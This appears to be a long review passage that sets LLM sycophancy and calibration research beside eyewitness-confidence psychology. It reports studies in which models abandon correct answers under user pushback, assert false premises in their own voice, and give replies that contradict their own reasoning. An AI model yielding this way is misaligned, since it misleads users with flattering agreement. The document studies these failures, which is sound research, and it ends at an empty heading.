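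In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that SycEval, a published test of sycophancy, also failed to separate the effect of doubt from that of a competing answer. SycEval reported that models yield more to a user's objection made before they answer than to one made afterwards. But in its milder versions, only the early objection named an answer. When Gupta and colleagues wrote a late objection that also named one, models gave the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often. With an answer named in both objections, models yielded more to the late one in three of five comparisons.

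Moving an instruction about the format of the answer from the objection to the original question made one small model yield more often, by 19 points, and another less often, by 8 points, on the same questions. A difference between two models on a single test may therefore depend on prompt details unrelated to disagreement.

### Persistent errors and the effect of evidence

Tran tested common advice for dealing with a chatbot's mistakes on the 81 answers that stayed wrong when the question was asked again. Asking repeatedly, up to the fifth turn, fixed two. Starting a fresh chat with the original question fixed none. Giving the model the option to abstain also fixed none, although it abstained on 94% of these questions, as well as 62% of the questions it had answered correctly. Supplying the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

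The fresh-chat result is not very surprising, because Tran set the models to choose the most probable token at every step. The same question in an empty conversation should therefore produce nearly the same answer. Commercial chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so they could give a different answer in a fresh chat. The result does show that the error came from the model's response to the question rather than from the conversation.

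Two preregistered replications, with larger sets of persistent errors and three other models, supported the main finding. Tran had set a limit of 15% in advance, and messages without an answer corrected a smaller share of the errors than that in every model. Under a different scoring method, one such message corrected exactly 15% of the errors with Llama 3 8B.

To test the effect of evidence, Tran showed the models one sentence from documents about each question. The models corrected 67–76% of persistent errors when shown the best-matching sentence that contained the answer, compared with 2–12% when shown the best-matching sentence that did not. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on questions the four models had answered correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

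A sentence that states the answer should help a model that reasons from evidence, but it would also help a model that copies any plausible name from the user's message, and Tran's results do not show which the models were doing. The harm from irrelevant sentences suggests that the models were at least partly responding to the presence of new text, whether or not it supported a different answer.

### Frontier models in 2026

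Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They asked each model for a verdict on short moral stories, then replayed the conversation with and without one line of pushback. A model can change its verdict when simply asked again, so they subtracted the percentage of verdicts that changed without pushback from the percentage that changed with it. The table gives the difference in percentage points for four of the models.

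| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 15 |

Across ten of the models, a model's rank under one kind of pushback barely predicted its rank under the other. This is logically odd because the stories allowed only two verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", so a user who disputes one implies the other. The models still responded differently to implied and stated opinions, though Claude Opus 5 hardly moved under either.

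The effect also depended on how consistently the model had given the same verdict. Huang and Zhang asked for each verdict 21 times beforehand. Pushback changed verdicts about 40 points more often when those answers were divided than when all 21 agreed. A stated opinion still moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points on stories where it had always given the same verdict.

Moral stories have no agreed right answer, so these changes are not necessarily errors. On arithmetic problems, where the right answer was known, the same pushback had opposite effects on two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and when it did, about 85–94% of its replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without any visible calculation, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often the models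 changed their answers would count both behaviors as sycophancy. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so they might do better in ordinary use.

A single objection is also a mild test of whether a model will keep its answer. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to play a mistaken user who never gave in and made a new argument at each turn, for up to 25 turns. Some conversations began with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. Others began with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim or stereotype in its own voice.

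| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | False premise, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-premise figures include the 2–8% of conversations in which the model failed to correct the premise at the first turn. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models tested, but it also played the user and judged the replies, which could have affected its own results. A person who checked 100 of its judgments agreed with 88.

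A 25-turn argument about traffic lights is unlikely in practice, but these models often gave way within five turns. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20–26% for other tactics. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

Tang and colleagues also read the written reasoning of the models that reveal it. In 50–89% of the collapses they examined, depending on the model and type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning called agreement a lie and included a planned correction, which the reply left out. The researchers take this pattern as evidence that models yield to please the user. The pattern does show that yielding often isn't a loss of knowledge, but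 written reasoning may not reveal what caused the reply.

The experiment didn't include a comparison with a persistent user who was right, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 Terra is better at judging arguments or only slower to change its position.

### Calibration after an objection

These figures don't show whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. If a model changes a right answer to a wrong one but reports low confidence in the new answer, the user at least has a warning. Zhang and colleagues test for this with ECE@T, their measure of ECE at turn T.

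Calculating ECE over both turns combined can hide large calibration errors at each turn. For example, suppose a model is always 70% confident, but is right 90% of the time at the first turn and 50% at the second. Its accuracy over both turns is 70%, so its overall ECE is zero. But its ECE at each turn is 20 points, because it is underconfident before the objection and overconfident after it.

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and replied with a message drawn at random from a list of persuasive messages. These ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to insults, and one suggested another answer. The researchers measured confidence by token probabilities and found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.43 points at the first turn to 26.41 at the second. The model became overconfident because its accuracy fell and its confidence did not fall enough to match.

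On average across three sets of questions, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the message. A user who took rising confidence as a sign of a better answer would often have been misled.

ECE on the same questions also rose for methods other than token probabilities, by 20 points for verbalized confidence, 10 for P(True) and 8 for repeated sampling. Averaged across methods, ECE rose by about 3 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 10 for Llama.

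Testing a model only on first answers can miss this weakness. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's expected calibration error on a standard set of test questions rose by only 0.6 points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### A calibrator for conversations

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MTCal, is a small neural network that estimates confidence from the language model's activations. It averages the last layer's activations over the tokens and turns the average into a single number. Training MTCal does not change the language model.

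The researchers trained MTCal on 800 questions. They sorted the answers at each turn into bins by token probability, calculated the accuracy in each bin, and trained the network to predict that accuracy. If 40% of the second-turn answers in a bin were right, the target for each of them was 0.4, rather than 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, MTCal's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5.0 points at the first turn and 2.3 at the second. Training without separating the turns raised the second-turn ECE to 21 points. MTCal also worked nearly as well on two question sets it had not been trained on.

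MTCal improved calibration much more than it improved the ability to pick out wrong answers. Its Brier score over all turns was 0.200, compared with 0.222 for unadjusted token probabilities. Always giving 50% confidence would score 0.25. A calibrator can achieve a low ECE by giving every answer the same confidence, as Ana did in the quiz example.

One conversation shows how the calibrator, MTCal, can use earlier turns. The model correctly named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal gave this answer a confidence of 0.65. Confidence rose to 0.75 as the model repeated the answer despite objections, then fell to 0.44 when the model switched to Henry of Grosmont. The rise could be justified if answers a model keeps through several objections are more often right.

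MTCal only estimates confidence, so the model may still give in to pushback. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a second method, ConfChat, which uses MTCal's estimates to choose the words of the reply and gives weight to the words the model favoured at the first turn. ConfChat kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable over repeated persuasion. Both methods need access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can't apply them to most commercial models. The researchers tested both methods only on short answers.

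### Disagreement among measures of confidence

Tran applied four measures of confidence, including the probe trained on the model's first answers, to the same conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the average change in each measure from the first turn to the second, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| The user's message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
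| Asks again | −10 | +14 | +15 | +1 |
| Agrees with the answer | −10 | +14 | +15 | 0 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives a wrong one | −17 | +2 | −3 | −26 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives the right one | −15 | +9 | +17 | 0 |

Asking again could appear to make the model less confident, more confident or neither, depending on which of these measures is used. Changes in calibration also depend on the measure. After a user argued for a wrong answer, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 23 to 41 points for token probabilities but fell from 50 to 38 for stated confidence. The fall wasn't a useful improvement, since stated confidence remained about 30 points below accuracy.

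Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on questions from the same collection and found that the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 44 to 58 points after persuasion. The two teams used different messages and asked for confidence ratings in different ways. They agree that token probabilities become less well calibrated after persuasion, but it is unclear whether the calibration of stated confidence improves or worsens.

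Neither the fall in stated confidence nor the probe's rise on wrong answers carried over to most other models. Stated confidence fell after all four messages only in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Phi-4 it rose after all four. Tran also predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion and reports that this prediction failed. The disagreement among the measures did hold across models.

### Agreement, disagreement and the witness

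The closest counterpart to an officer's "Good, you identified the suspect" is a user's "Yes, that's correct." Praise had a large effect on how certain witnesses remembered being. In Qwen 2.5 7B, agreement had almost exactly the same effect on all four measures as asking the question again. The model's token probability rose by 14 points, but it rose just as much without the praise. A likelier cause is that the model's earlier answer was now in its context, which made the same words easier to predict.

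Telling witnesses they were wrong usually affected their reports much less than praise did, whereas telling a model it was wrong could make it abandon more than half of its right answers. The comparison is loose, because researchers asked the models to answer again but asked the witnesses how certain they had been at the time, without inviting them to choose another face.

A model that switches answers after an objection can become underconfident in its old answer and overconfident in its new one. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Canberra a probability of 70% and Sydney 20%. The user says it's Sydney, and the model changes the probabilities to 25% and 70%. If the model's first answer is right in 60% of such disputes and the user's answer in 30%, the model is now 35 points underconfident in Canberra and 40 points overconfident in Sydney. Both errors occur because the model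 gave the user's opinion too much weight.

Token probability can add to the second error, because a model can easily repeat a name that the user has just written. In Tran's experiment, however, when Qwen 2.5 7B had switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, its P(True) was on average 85 points lower than before. By that measure, the model had adopted an answer to which it gave a low probability of being true. DeepSeek V4 Pro similarly agreed about the traffic lights after describing agreement as a lie in its reasoning.

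## How repeated questioning and commitment harden a witness's identification

A witness can become surer of an identification even if nobody praises it. Before a trial, she may describe the crime to several officers, see the suspect's face more than once and practise her testimony with a prosecutor. Three processes can raise her confidence. Recalling a memory several times makes it come to mind more easily, and she may take that ease as a sign that the memory is accurate. Once she has identified a man to the police, she may feel bound to stand by her choice. His face may also look familiar because she saw it in an earlier lineup, although she believes she remembers it from the crime.

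Repeated recall can make a witness surer of any detail, such as the colour of a coat. Commitment requires an earlier choice, while familiarity requires only that she has seen the face before, whether or not she chose it. Researchers use these differences to separate the three processes.

### Repeated questions

Shaw and McClure (1996), in *Repeated postevent questioning can lead to elevated levels of eyewitness confidence*, staged an interruption in a college classroom and then questioned the people who had seen it. In one experiment, 57 witnesses answered questions five times over five weeks. In another, 79 did so three times over five days. The last session included both questions they had already answered and new ones. Witnesses were more confident in their answers to the repeated questions but no more accurate. They gave both sets of answers in the same session, so the passage of time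 can't explain the difference.

Repeated questioning seems to raise people's confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. *Increases in Eyewitness Confidence Resulting from Postevent Questioning* (Shaw, 1996) describes three experiments in which people saw slides, chose answers to questions about them and were then questioned further. Their confidence in wrong answers rose in all three experiments, but their confidence in right answers rose only in the first. Accuracy did not improve. Shaw attributes the rise in confidence to retrieval fluency, meaning that practice makes an answer easier to retrieve and people mistake that ease for accuracy.

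An older experiment by Kelley and Lindsay supports the second half of this explanation. They showed some people possible answers before a general knowledge test. When people had already seen an answer, they gave it faster and with more confidence, whether it was right or wrong.

*Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022) explains why practice might make wrong memories more fluent while changing correct ones less. A correct memory usually comes to mind easily from the start, so practice can't make it much easier to recall. A wrong one tends to come with pauses and phrases such as "I think", so its fluency has more room to improve.

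Researchers showed 56 people a film of an assault, interviewed them and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. On four occasions over the next two weeks, half of the participants wrote down everything they remembered. Everyone then returned for a second interview. The researchers report that repetition raised confidence in incorrect memories, which can make confidence less informative about accuracy. But confidence still predicted accuracy after the two weeks, and so did pauses and hedges, even among people who had repeatedly written down their memories.

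Confidence can also fall between interviews. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory in later investigative interviews* (2025), witnesses gave a first account either to a person or to a chatbot. Those who spoke to a person were more confident at first, but their confidence had dropped significantly by the second interview. The chatbot group's confidence started lower and stayed about the same. The researchers tentatively suggest that the interviewer's efforts to put witnesses at ease had raised their initial confidence. Confidence didn't predict accuracy at either interview, so even a first statement, made before any other questioning, is not necessarily informative.

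### Briefing before cross-examination

Lawyers often have good reason to take a witness through her evidence again, because the other side will question her in court. Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981), in *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*, studied how this preparation affects a witness's confidence. They staged a theft in front of 80 people who did not know it was an experiment, then showed them a picture lineup with or without the thief. Someone playing a prosecutor briefed half of the witnesses who had identified the thief and half of those who had identified an innocent person. He suggested that they rehearse answers to questions they might face in cross-examination.

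Briefed witnesses were more confident that they had identified the thief. Most of the increase came from mistaken witnesses, and after the briefing confidence no longer predicted accuracy. The researchers then showed the cross-examinations of 38 witnesses to 152 mock jurors, who were significantly more likely to vote guilty if the witness had been briefed.

Each combination of accuracy and briefing had only nine or ten witnesses, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The cause is also unclear. The witnesses may have answered more fluently after rehearsing, thought of reasons to defend their choice, or inferred that a prosecutor wouldn't prepare a witness he thought was wrong. In a real case, that inference would be a form of feedback, even if the prosecutor never commented on the identification.

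### Mugshots and repeated lineups

Repeated tests of face recognition pose a further problem, because each test shows the witness the face again. Lin, Strube and Roediger (2019), in *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, describe the case of St. Clair Steward in New York. Detectives searched a database of photographs for black men of roughly the right height who had been arrested in any of three precincts. The witness picked the 31st photograph, which was of Steward, and picked him again in a later lineup. Steward spent two months in jail before DNA evidence cleared him.

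The witness might have repeated the mistake, even though the second identification looked like confirmation. Steward's face was familiar from the photographs, and the witness had already told the police he was the man. The witness could also have inferred from seeing Steward again that the police suspected him.

Deffenbacher, Bornstein and Penrod (2006), in *Mugshot Exposure Effects*, combined the results of many mugshot experiments. Looking through mugshots did not significantly reduce witnesses' ability to identify the culprit if nobody from the mugshots appeared in the later lineup. The harm therefore comes mainly from seeing one of those faces again, rather than from seeing many extra faces.

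Their analysis also covered 19 tests of whether witnesses recognise a face but confuse where they saw it. The effect was more than twice as large when witnesses had seen an innocent person's mugshot around the time they saw the culprit as when they had seen that person only as a bystander. Police who show a witness an innocent suspect's photograph may therefore raise the risk of a misidentification more than if the witness had only seen the suspect near the crime.

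Familiarity can also protect a guilty person. In an experiment by Hinz and Pezdek, 76% of witnesses identified the culprit when he appeared among entirely new fillers. When one of the fillers had also appeared in an earlier lineup, 42% did. Some of these witnesses may have chosen that filler the first time, so commitment could have contributed to the drop.

Researchers can isolate familiarity by studying witnesses who saw a person at the first test and did not choose him. If these witnesses choose him later, they can't be standing by an earlier identification. Godfrey and Clark tested witnesses with a showup, in which police present one person alone, and then with a lineup. When the tests were 30 minutes apart, witnesses generally made the same decision both times. When the tests were a week apart, more witnesses switched from not choosing the suspect to choosing him. They may have remembered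 his face but forgotten where they had seen it, though some might have guessed that the police still suspected him.

Researchers can isolate the effect of commitment only if no single face is uniquely familiar in the second lineup. Lin and colleagues therefore showed witnesses the same lineup twice, with the same fillers. In one experiment, 591 people completed the lineups three days apart. In the other, 883 people completed them one or five days apart. Witnesses still tended to stay with their first decision, even when it was wrong.

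That tendency may not come from wanting to be consistent. If an innocent man's face is the best match for a witness's memory on Monday, it will probably be the best match on Thursday too. A stricter experiment would show everyone the same face at the first viewing but ask only some of them, chosen at random, to make a decision about it. Any difference between the groups at the second test would then come from having made that decision.

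Commitment and familiarity can make witnesses repeat an error without making them more confident in it. Godfrey and Clark found that witnesses who chose the suspect in both identification tests were more confident in the second, but Steblay and colleagues found no such increase. A repeated test may therefore do harm more by giving the impression that the witness has confirmed her choice than by raising her confidence.

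### The argument for testing only once

Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021), in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, conclude that police should never test a witness twice with the same suspect, and that this rule should also bar asking the witness to identify the suspect again in court.

An officer might show a witness a lineup and ask whether she sees the person who stole a car. The question brings the crime to mind, including the thief's face, and she compares each face in the lineup with that memory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the paper, these comparisons also leave her with a detailed new memory of every face in the lineup. At a second test, the suspect's face matches this new memory even if he is innocent, and she may think the match comes from the crime. All this can happen when both lineups are fair and the officer says nothing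 improper.

The earlier signal detection calculation for a strong memory (d′ = 2) illustrates the effect. Suppose a second test differs only in that having seen a suspect once makes his match one standard deviation stronger, whether or not he is guilty.

| Test | Guilty suspects above the threshold | Innocent suspects above the threshold | High-confidence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 2.3% | 96% |
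| Second | 84% | 16% | 84% |

The witness identifies more guilty suspects with high confidence at the second test than at the first, but also about seven times as many innocent ones. She could restore the original accuracy by raising her threshold by one standard deviation, but she would have to know how much of the familiarity came from the earlier lineup.

A second identification is also much weaker evidence than it appears, because it isn't independent of the first. In the earlier base-rate example, where one suspect in five was guilty, 88% of confident identifications made before feedback were correct. A second confident identification that was independent and equally informative would raise the probability of guilt to 99.6%. But Valentine and colleagues found that 88% of witnesses who chose someone in a showup chose him again in a lineup, regardless of whether they had been right. If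 accurate and mistaken witnesses are equally likely to repeat their choice, the repetition adds no evidence of guilt and the probability stays at 88%.

### The Flores case

Wixted and colleagues apply their argument to a case in which a witness did not identify the suspect at first but was certain of him at trial. In January 1998 someone shot Betty Black during an attempted robbery at her home in Farmers Branch, Texas. Her neighbour Jill Barganier had seen two men get out of a Volkswagen and approach the house. According to Law360's *The Hypnosis That Helped Send A Man To Death Row*, she described two white men with long hair and identified Richard Childs as the driver. Police also showed her a photograph of Charles Flores, a Latino man with short, shaved hair, and she did not identify him. At the trial 13 months after the murder, she said she was "100%" certain that he was one of the men.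 The jury convicted Flores, and he is still on death row.

Wixted and colleagues argue that Barganier's evidence is "actually probative of innocence when properly understood", because her first description did not fit Flores and she rejected the first lineup that included him. A juror might instead think that she finally recognised him when she saw him in person. According to Law360, the jury never heard her early descriptions.

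Familiarity explains her change of mind better than commitment or practice, which should both have strengthened her original account. But she could also have seen his face outside the photo lineup. Davis Vanguard's *Supreme Court to Review Texas Death Row Case Involving Hypnotized Witness* (2026) reports the defence's statement that the media repeatedly showed his photograph and that he was the only Hispanic person in the courtroom when she identified him.

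A police officer had also hypnotised Barganier a few days after the murder. Law360's *Justices Decline Review In Texas Hypnosis Death Row Case* reports that he asked whether the man's hair was short or shaved, and she indicated that it was not. He then told her she might remember other things as time went on. She failed to pick Flores from a lineup after this session, according to the Dallas Observer's *US Supreme Court denies appeal of man on Texas death row* (2026). With so many influences before the trial, the case can't show how much the lineup itself contributed to her later certainty.

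People can also put too much weight on a rejection. If half of suspects were guilty, and witnesses rejected lineups with and without the culprit at the rates in Wells's experiment, about 40% of the rejected lineups would have included the culprit. Barganier's description of a long-haired white man is stronger evidence than her rejection of the lineup, because it doesn't match Flores at all.

Barganier's early evidence also can't settle whether Flores was involved. Prosecutors charged him as an accomplice, and Childs later admitted to being the shooter. The Dallas Observer reports that Childs abandoned the Volkswagen behind Flores's trailer, and that Flores admitted burning it and fleeing to Mexico. This evidence doesn't depend on Barganier's memory, but it doesn't place Flores at the house, and no physical evidence did either.

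The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals turned down Flores's latest appeal in 2025. Texas Public Radio (2025) reports that Wixted told a Dallas audience in 2024 that Barganier's initial failure to identify Flores points to Flores's innocence. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Flores's lawyer, Gretchen Sween, responded that the initial tests of an eyewitness's memory "are the only reliable ones". Wixted makes the weaker, more defensible claim that the first test is the most reliable.

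### When a later test may still be useful

A second lineup changes a witness's memory, but it does not necessarily make their confidence uninformative. The main evidence for this comes from experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which highly confident identifications were highly accurate at both the first and the second lineup, whatever the delay.

But Lin and colleagues' procedure differed from the usual investigation. Every face in their second lineup was equally familiar, whereas police often repeat only the suspect's. Their witnesses waited a few days, while months may pass before a trial, and a defendant in court has no fillers beside him. They acknowledge that police would find it difficult to repeat an entire lineup, though they could do so with photographs.

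A second test might also help if memory improved between attempts. People often recall more on a second attempt. It is less clear whether recognition improves in the same way. Bergstein and Erdelyi found that it did, but Payne and Roediger found no improvement with word lists.

When the first test is bad, the rule against retesting may mean losing a witness who could have identified a guilty man. If an officer shows a witness one photograph of the suspect and asks whether he is the man, a fair lineup the next day can't undo what she has seen. The rule therefore makes it more important for police to wait to test a witness until they have suitable fillers and some evidence against the suspect. They can still show the same witness a lineup with a different suspect, as they did after Barganier had identified Childs.

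The rule also applies only to recognising a suspect, not to describing a crime. A witness may remember something in her third interview that she left out of the first. In *That's not what you said the first time* (2016), people repeatedly tried to recall a list of items. Items they reported inconsistently were less accurate, and people with more inconsistencies were also less accurate about the items they reported every time. It made no difference to an item's accuracy whether people dropped it after an early attempt or added it in a later one. A court that applied this finding to witnesses would be no more suspicious of a detail first mentioned at trial than of one the witness mentioned early and later forgot. However, nobody suggested answers to these participants between attempts, as a detective or a newspaper might to a witness.

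## How a model's own earlier answers change its confidence

A witness who picks the same man from two lineups may be standing by her first choice, or his face may be the best match for her memory both times. Psychologists can't remove the first choice from her memory to find out which, but researchers can delete a language model's earlier answer from the context, ask again, and compare the result with the one they get when the earlier answer is left in.

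Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* and also tested how models respond to advice.

### A first answer shown or hidden

The main model was Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. It first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was always about 50% higher or lower than the true latitude. Gemma answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly.

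A second message then gave Gemma a chance to change its answer. In half of the conditions the first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". The message also described another language model, trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no advice, in which case "xx" replaced its answer too. The researchers invented the adviser, including its answers and accuracy, so they could combine every kind of advice with every level of accuracy. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

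The researchers measured confidence with token probabilities, which they had adjusted on separate questions to reduce calibration error. Before and after the advice, they measured Gemma's confidence in the option it had chosen first, even if it later switched.

The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
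| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% follows from the other figures in its column. It reflects randomness in the model's choice of tokens and the model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. When Gemma was shown its first answer and given no advice, it never changed that answer.

Gemma's confidence still rose in that condition, ending on average 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The second message contained no information about the city, and Gemma's accuracy stayed the same because its answers did. The rise is therefore a clear case of malleability. When the first answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice, the average error was only 0.001, so being asked twice did not by itself make Gemma overconfident.

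### The Bayesian benchmark

To decide whether confidence was too high or too low, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with the result of Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine a starting probability with new evidence. If *p* is the model's first confidence and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, its new confidence should be:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose the model is 0.80 confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The probability that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.24. The probability of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.70, or 0.14. The model's confidence should therefore fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, which is still high enough for it to keep its answer.

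When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. If that average applied in this example, the fall of 0.17 would become about 0.43, leaving confidence at 0.37. The model would then switch to the adviser's answer, even though the evidence still favoured its own.

Gemma did not overreact as much to agreement. If the same adviser had agreed, Gemma's confidence should have risen from 0.80 to 0.90. Its average change after supporting advice was only 1.10 times the correct change, which would have raised its confidence to 0.91.

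The overreaction also appears in how confident Gemma had to be to keep its answer when the adviser disagreed. Under Bayes' rule, a model choosing between two options should keep its answer if its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. For each level of adviser accuracy, the researchers found the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which switching should begin to lose | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
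|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the top row, the prompt explained that 50% was random chance, so Gemma should have ignored the adviser. It still changed most of the answers it had given with confidence below 0.77. Just mentioning the other option seems to have swayed it, much as a wrong answer from the user swayed the models in Tran's experiments.

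The benchmark assumes that the adviser and the model make independent mistakes. But according to the prompt, both had learned from the same data, so they might make the same mistakes. If they do, their agreement should count for less than it does in the formula.

### Stubbornness and excessive doubt in one model

A chatbot may stubbornly defend an answer in one conversation and abandon a right answer at the first objection in another. Kumaran and colleagues explain this with two separate biases. Seeing its own answer raises the model's confidence in it, and opposing advice lowers that confidence too much. The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was, on average, above or below the Bayesian figure.

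| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The small error in the bottom right figure comes from two large errors that partly cancel. After subtracting the boost Gemma got from seeing its own answer, the researchers found that it still reacted about twice as strongly to disagreement as it should have. Suppose its first confidence was 0.70 and the adviser was 70% accurate. Confidence should fall by 0.20, to 0.50. A reaction twice that size would take it down to 0.30, and the boost of 0.21 would bring it back to 0.51, close to the correct value. Without an objection, only the boost would apply, and confidence would rise to 0.91.

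The balance between the two biases differs between models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 0.14 overconfident when it could see its earlier answer and got no advice. After opposing advice, it was 0.25 underconfident even when it could see that answer, and it switched 84% of the time, so a user who objected would have found it far too easy to persuade. Gemma 3 27B, a larger version of the main model, had almost no average error when it could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, because its two biases nearly cancelled out.

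With no advice and its earlier answer hidden, GPT-4o changed 35% of its answers and was underconfident by 0.15, so the hidden condition was not a neutral baseline. The "xx" and the invitation to change the answer may have suggested that something was wrong with it. For this model, part of the difference between the shown and hidden conditions could therefore come from hiding the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, because a sycophantic model should give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. Seeing its own earlier answer also shouldn't make such a model more confident in that answer. They suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential to criticism, but they did not compare models trained with and without such training.

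The two biases helped predict Gemma's behaviour on other tasks. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether it could see its first answer. The same statistical model then closely predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on maths problems.

### Why a visible answer raises confidence

Gemma might have kept its answers by copying the letter it had given before, without considering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues had it choose the even number from a pair, a task so easy that performance would be perfect. In one condition, they replaced the model's right answer with the wrong one. If the model only copied, it would keep the wrong answers as often as its own. It changed 74.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own.

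This result rules out blind copying but not a weaker tendency to favour an answer already in the context. The model still kept about a quarter of the obviously wrong answers, though misleading advice may explain some of these. The tendency could have a greater effect on latitude questions because the model is much less certain of the right answer.

A second possibility was that models give more weight to text in the context than to facts they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put their latitudes in the prompt, so the first answer and the facts were both in the context. The bias was about as large as before. The model changed 17.2% of its answers when its first answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden.

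In the third control, the only change was that the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the answer changed 33.2% of the time when the first answer was shown and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for consistency with the model's own choices.

If so, the model gives weight to the wrong evidence. Its own earlier answer adds almost nothing, because it came from the same knowledge that the model uses when it answers again. An answer from another model of similar size would provide some independent evidence. However, the control prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the usual prompt included no such remark about the model's own answer. The control may therefore have lowered the model's trust in the first answer as well as changing its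 apparent source.

People can also treat their own choices as evidence. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon in which people first chose between two directions for a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were strongly biased towards the direction they had just chosen. This resembles a witness's commitment to an identification, but the experiment involved no police officer or public statement to stand by.

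OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 42.6% of its answers when it couldn't see them and 18.1% when it could. The researchers couldn't measure its confidence because OpenAI did not release the model's token probabilities. All these models are now old, and the experiment doesn't show how large the bias is in current ones.

### Asking again without advice

In many conversations, the user repeats a question or asks for more detail without offering advice, and the context fills up with the model's own replies.

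*Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024) repeated the question "Are you sure?" several times and found that the model became more overconfident with each round. The model often began its reply by apologizing for an error, whether or not it had made one. A small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) used a more neutral request. It told Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that reads images and text, to reason further and answer again while all its earlier reasoning and answers stayed in the context. After one round, the model gave its answer a probability close to 100%, but its accuracy did not improve.

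Part of such a rise occurs because words already in the context are easy to repeat. When Tran asked Qwen 2.5 7B again and it was still wrong, its P(True) rose by only 1 point, but the output of Tran's accuracy probe rose by 38.

The 10-point fall in the model's stated confidence after this request depended on the wording. The request mentioned the possibility of error by telling the model not to change its answer "unless you are sure you were wrong". When the request was "Again, briefly", stated confidence fell by only 1 point. By the tenth turn, the model had corrected only three of the 81 persistent errors.

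### The self-anchoring preprint

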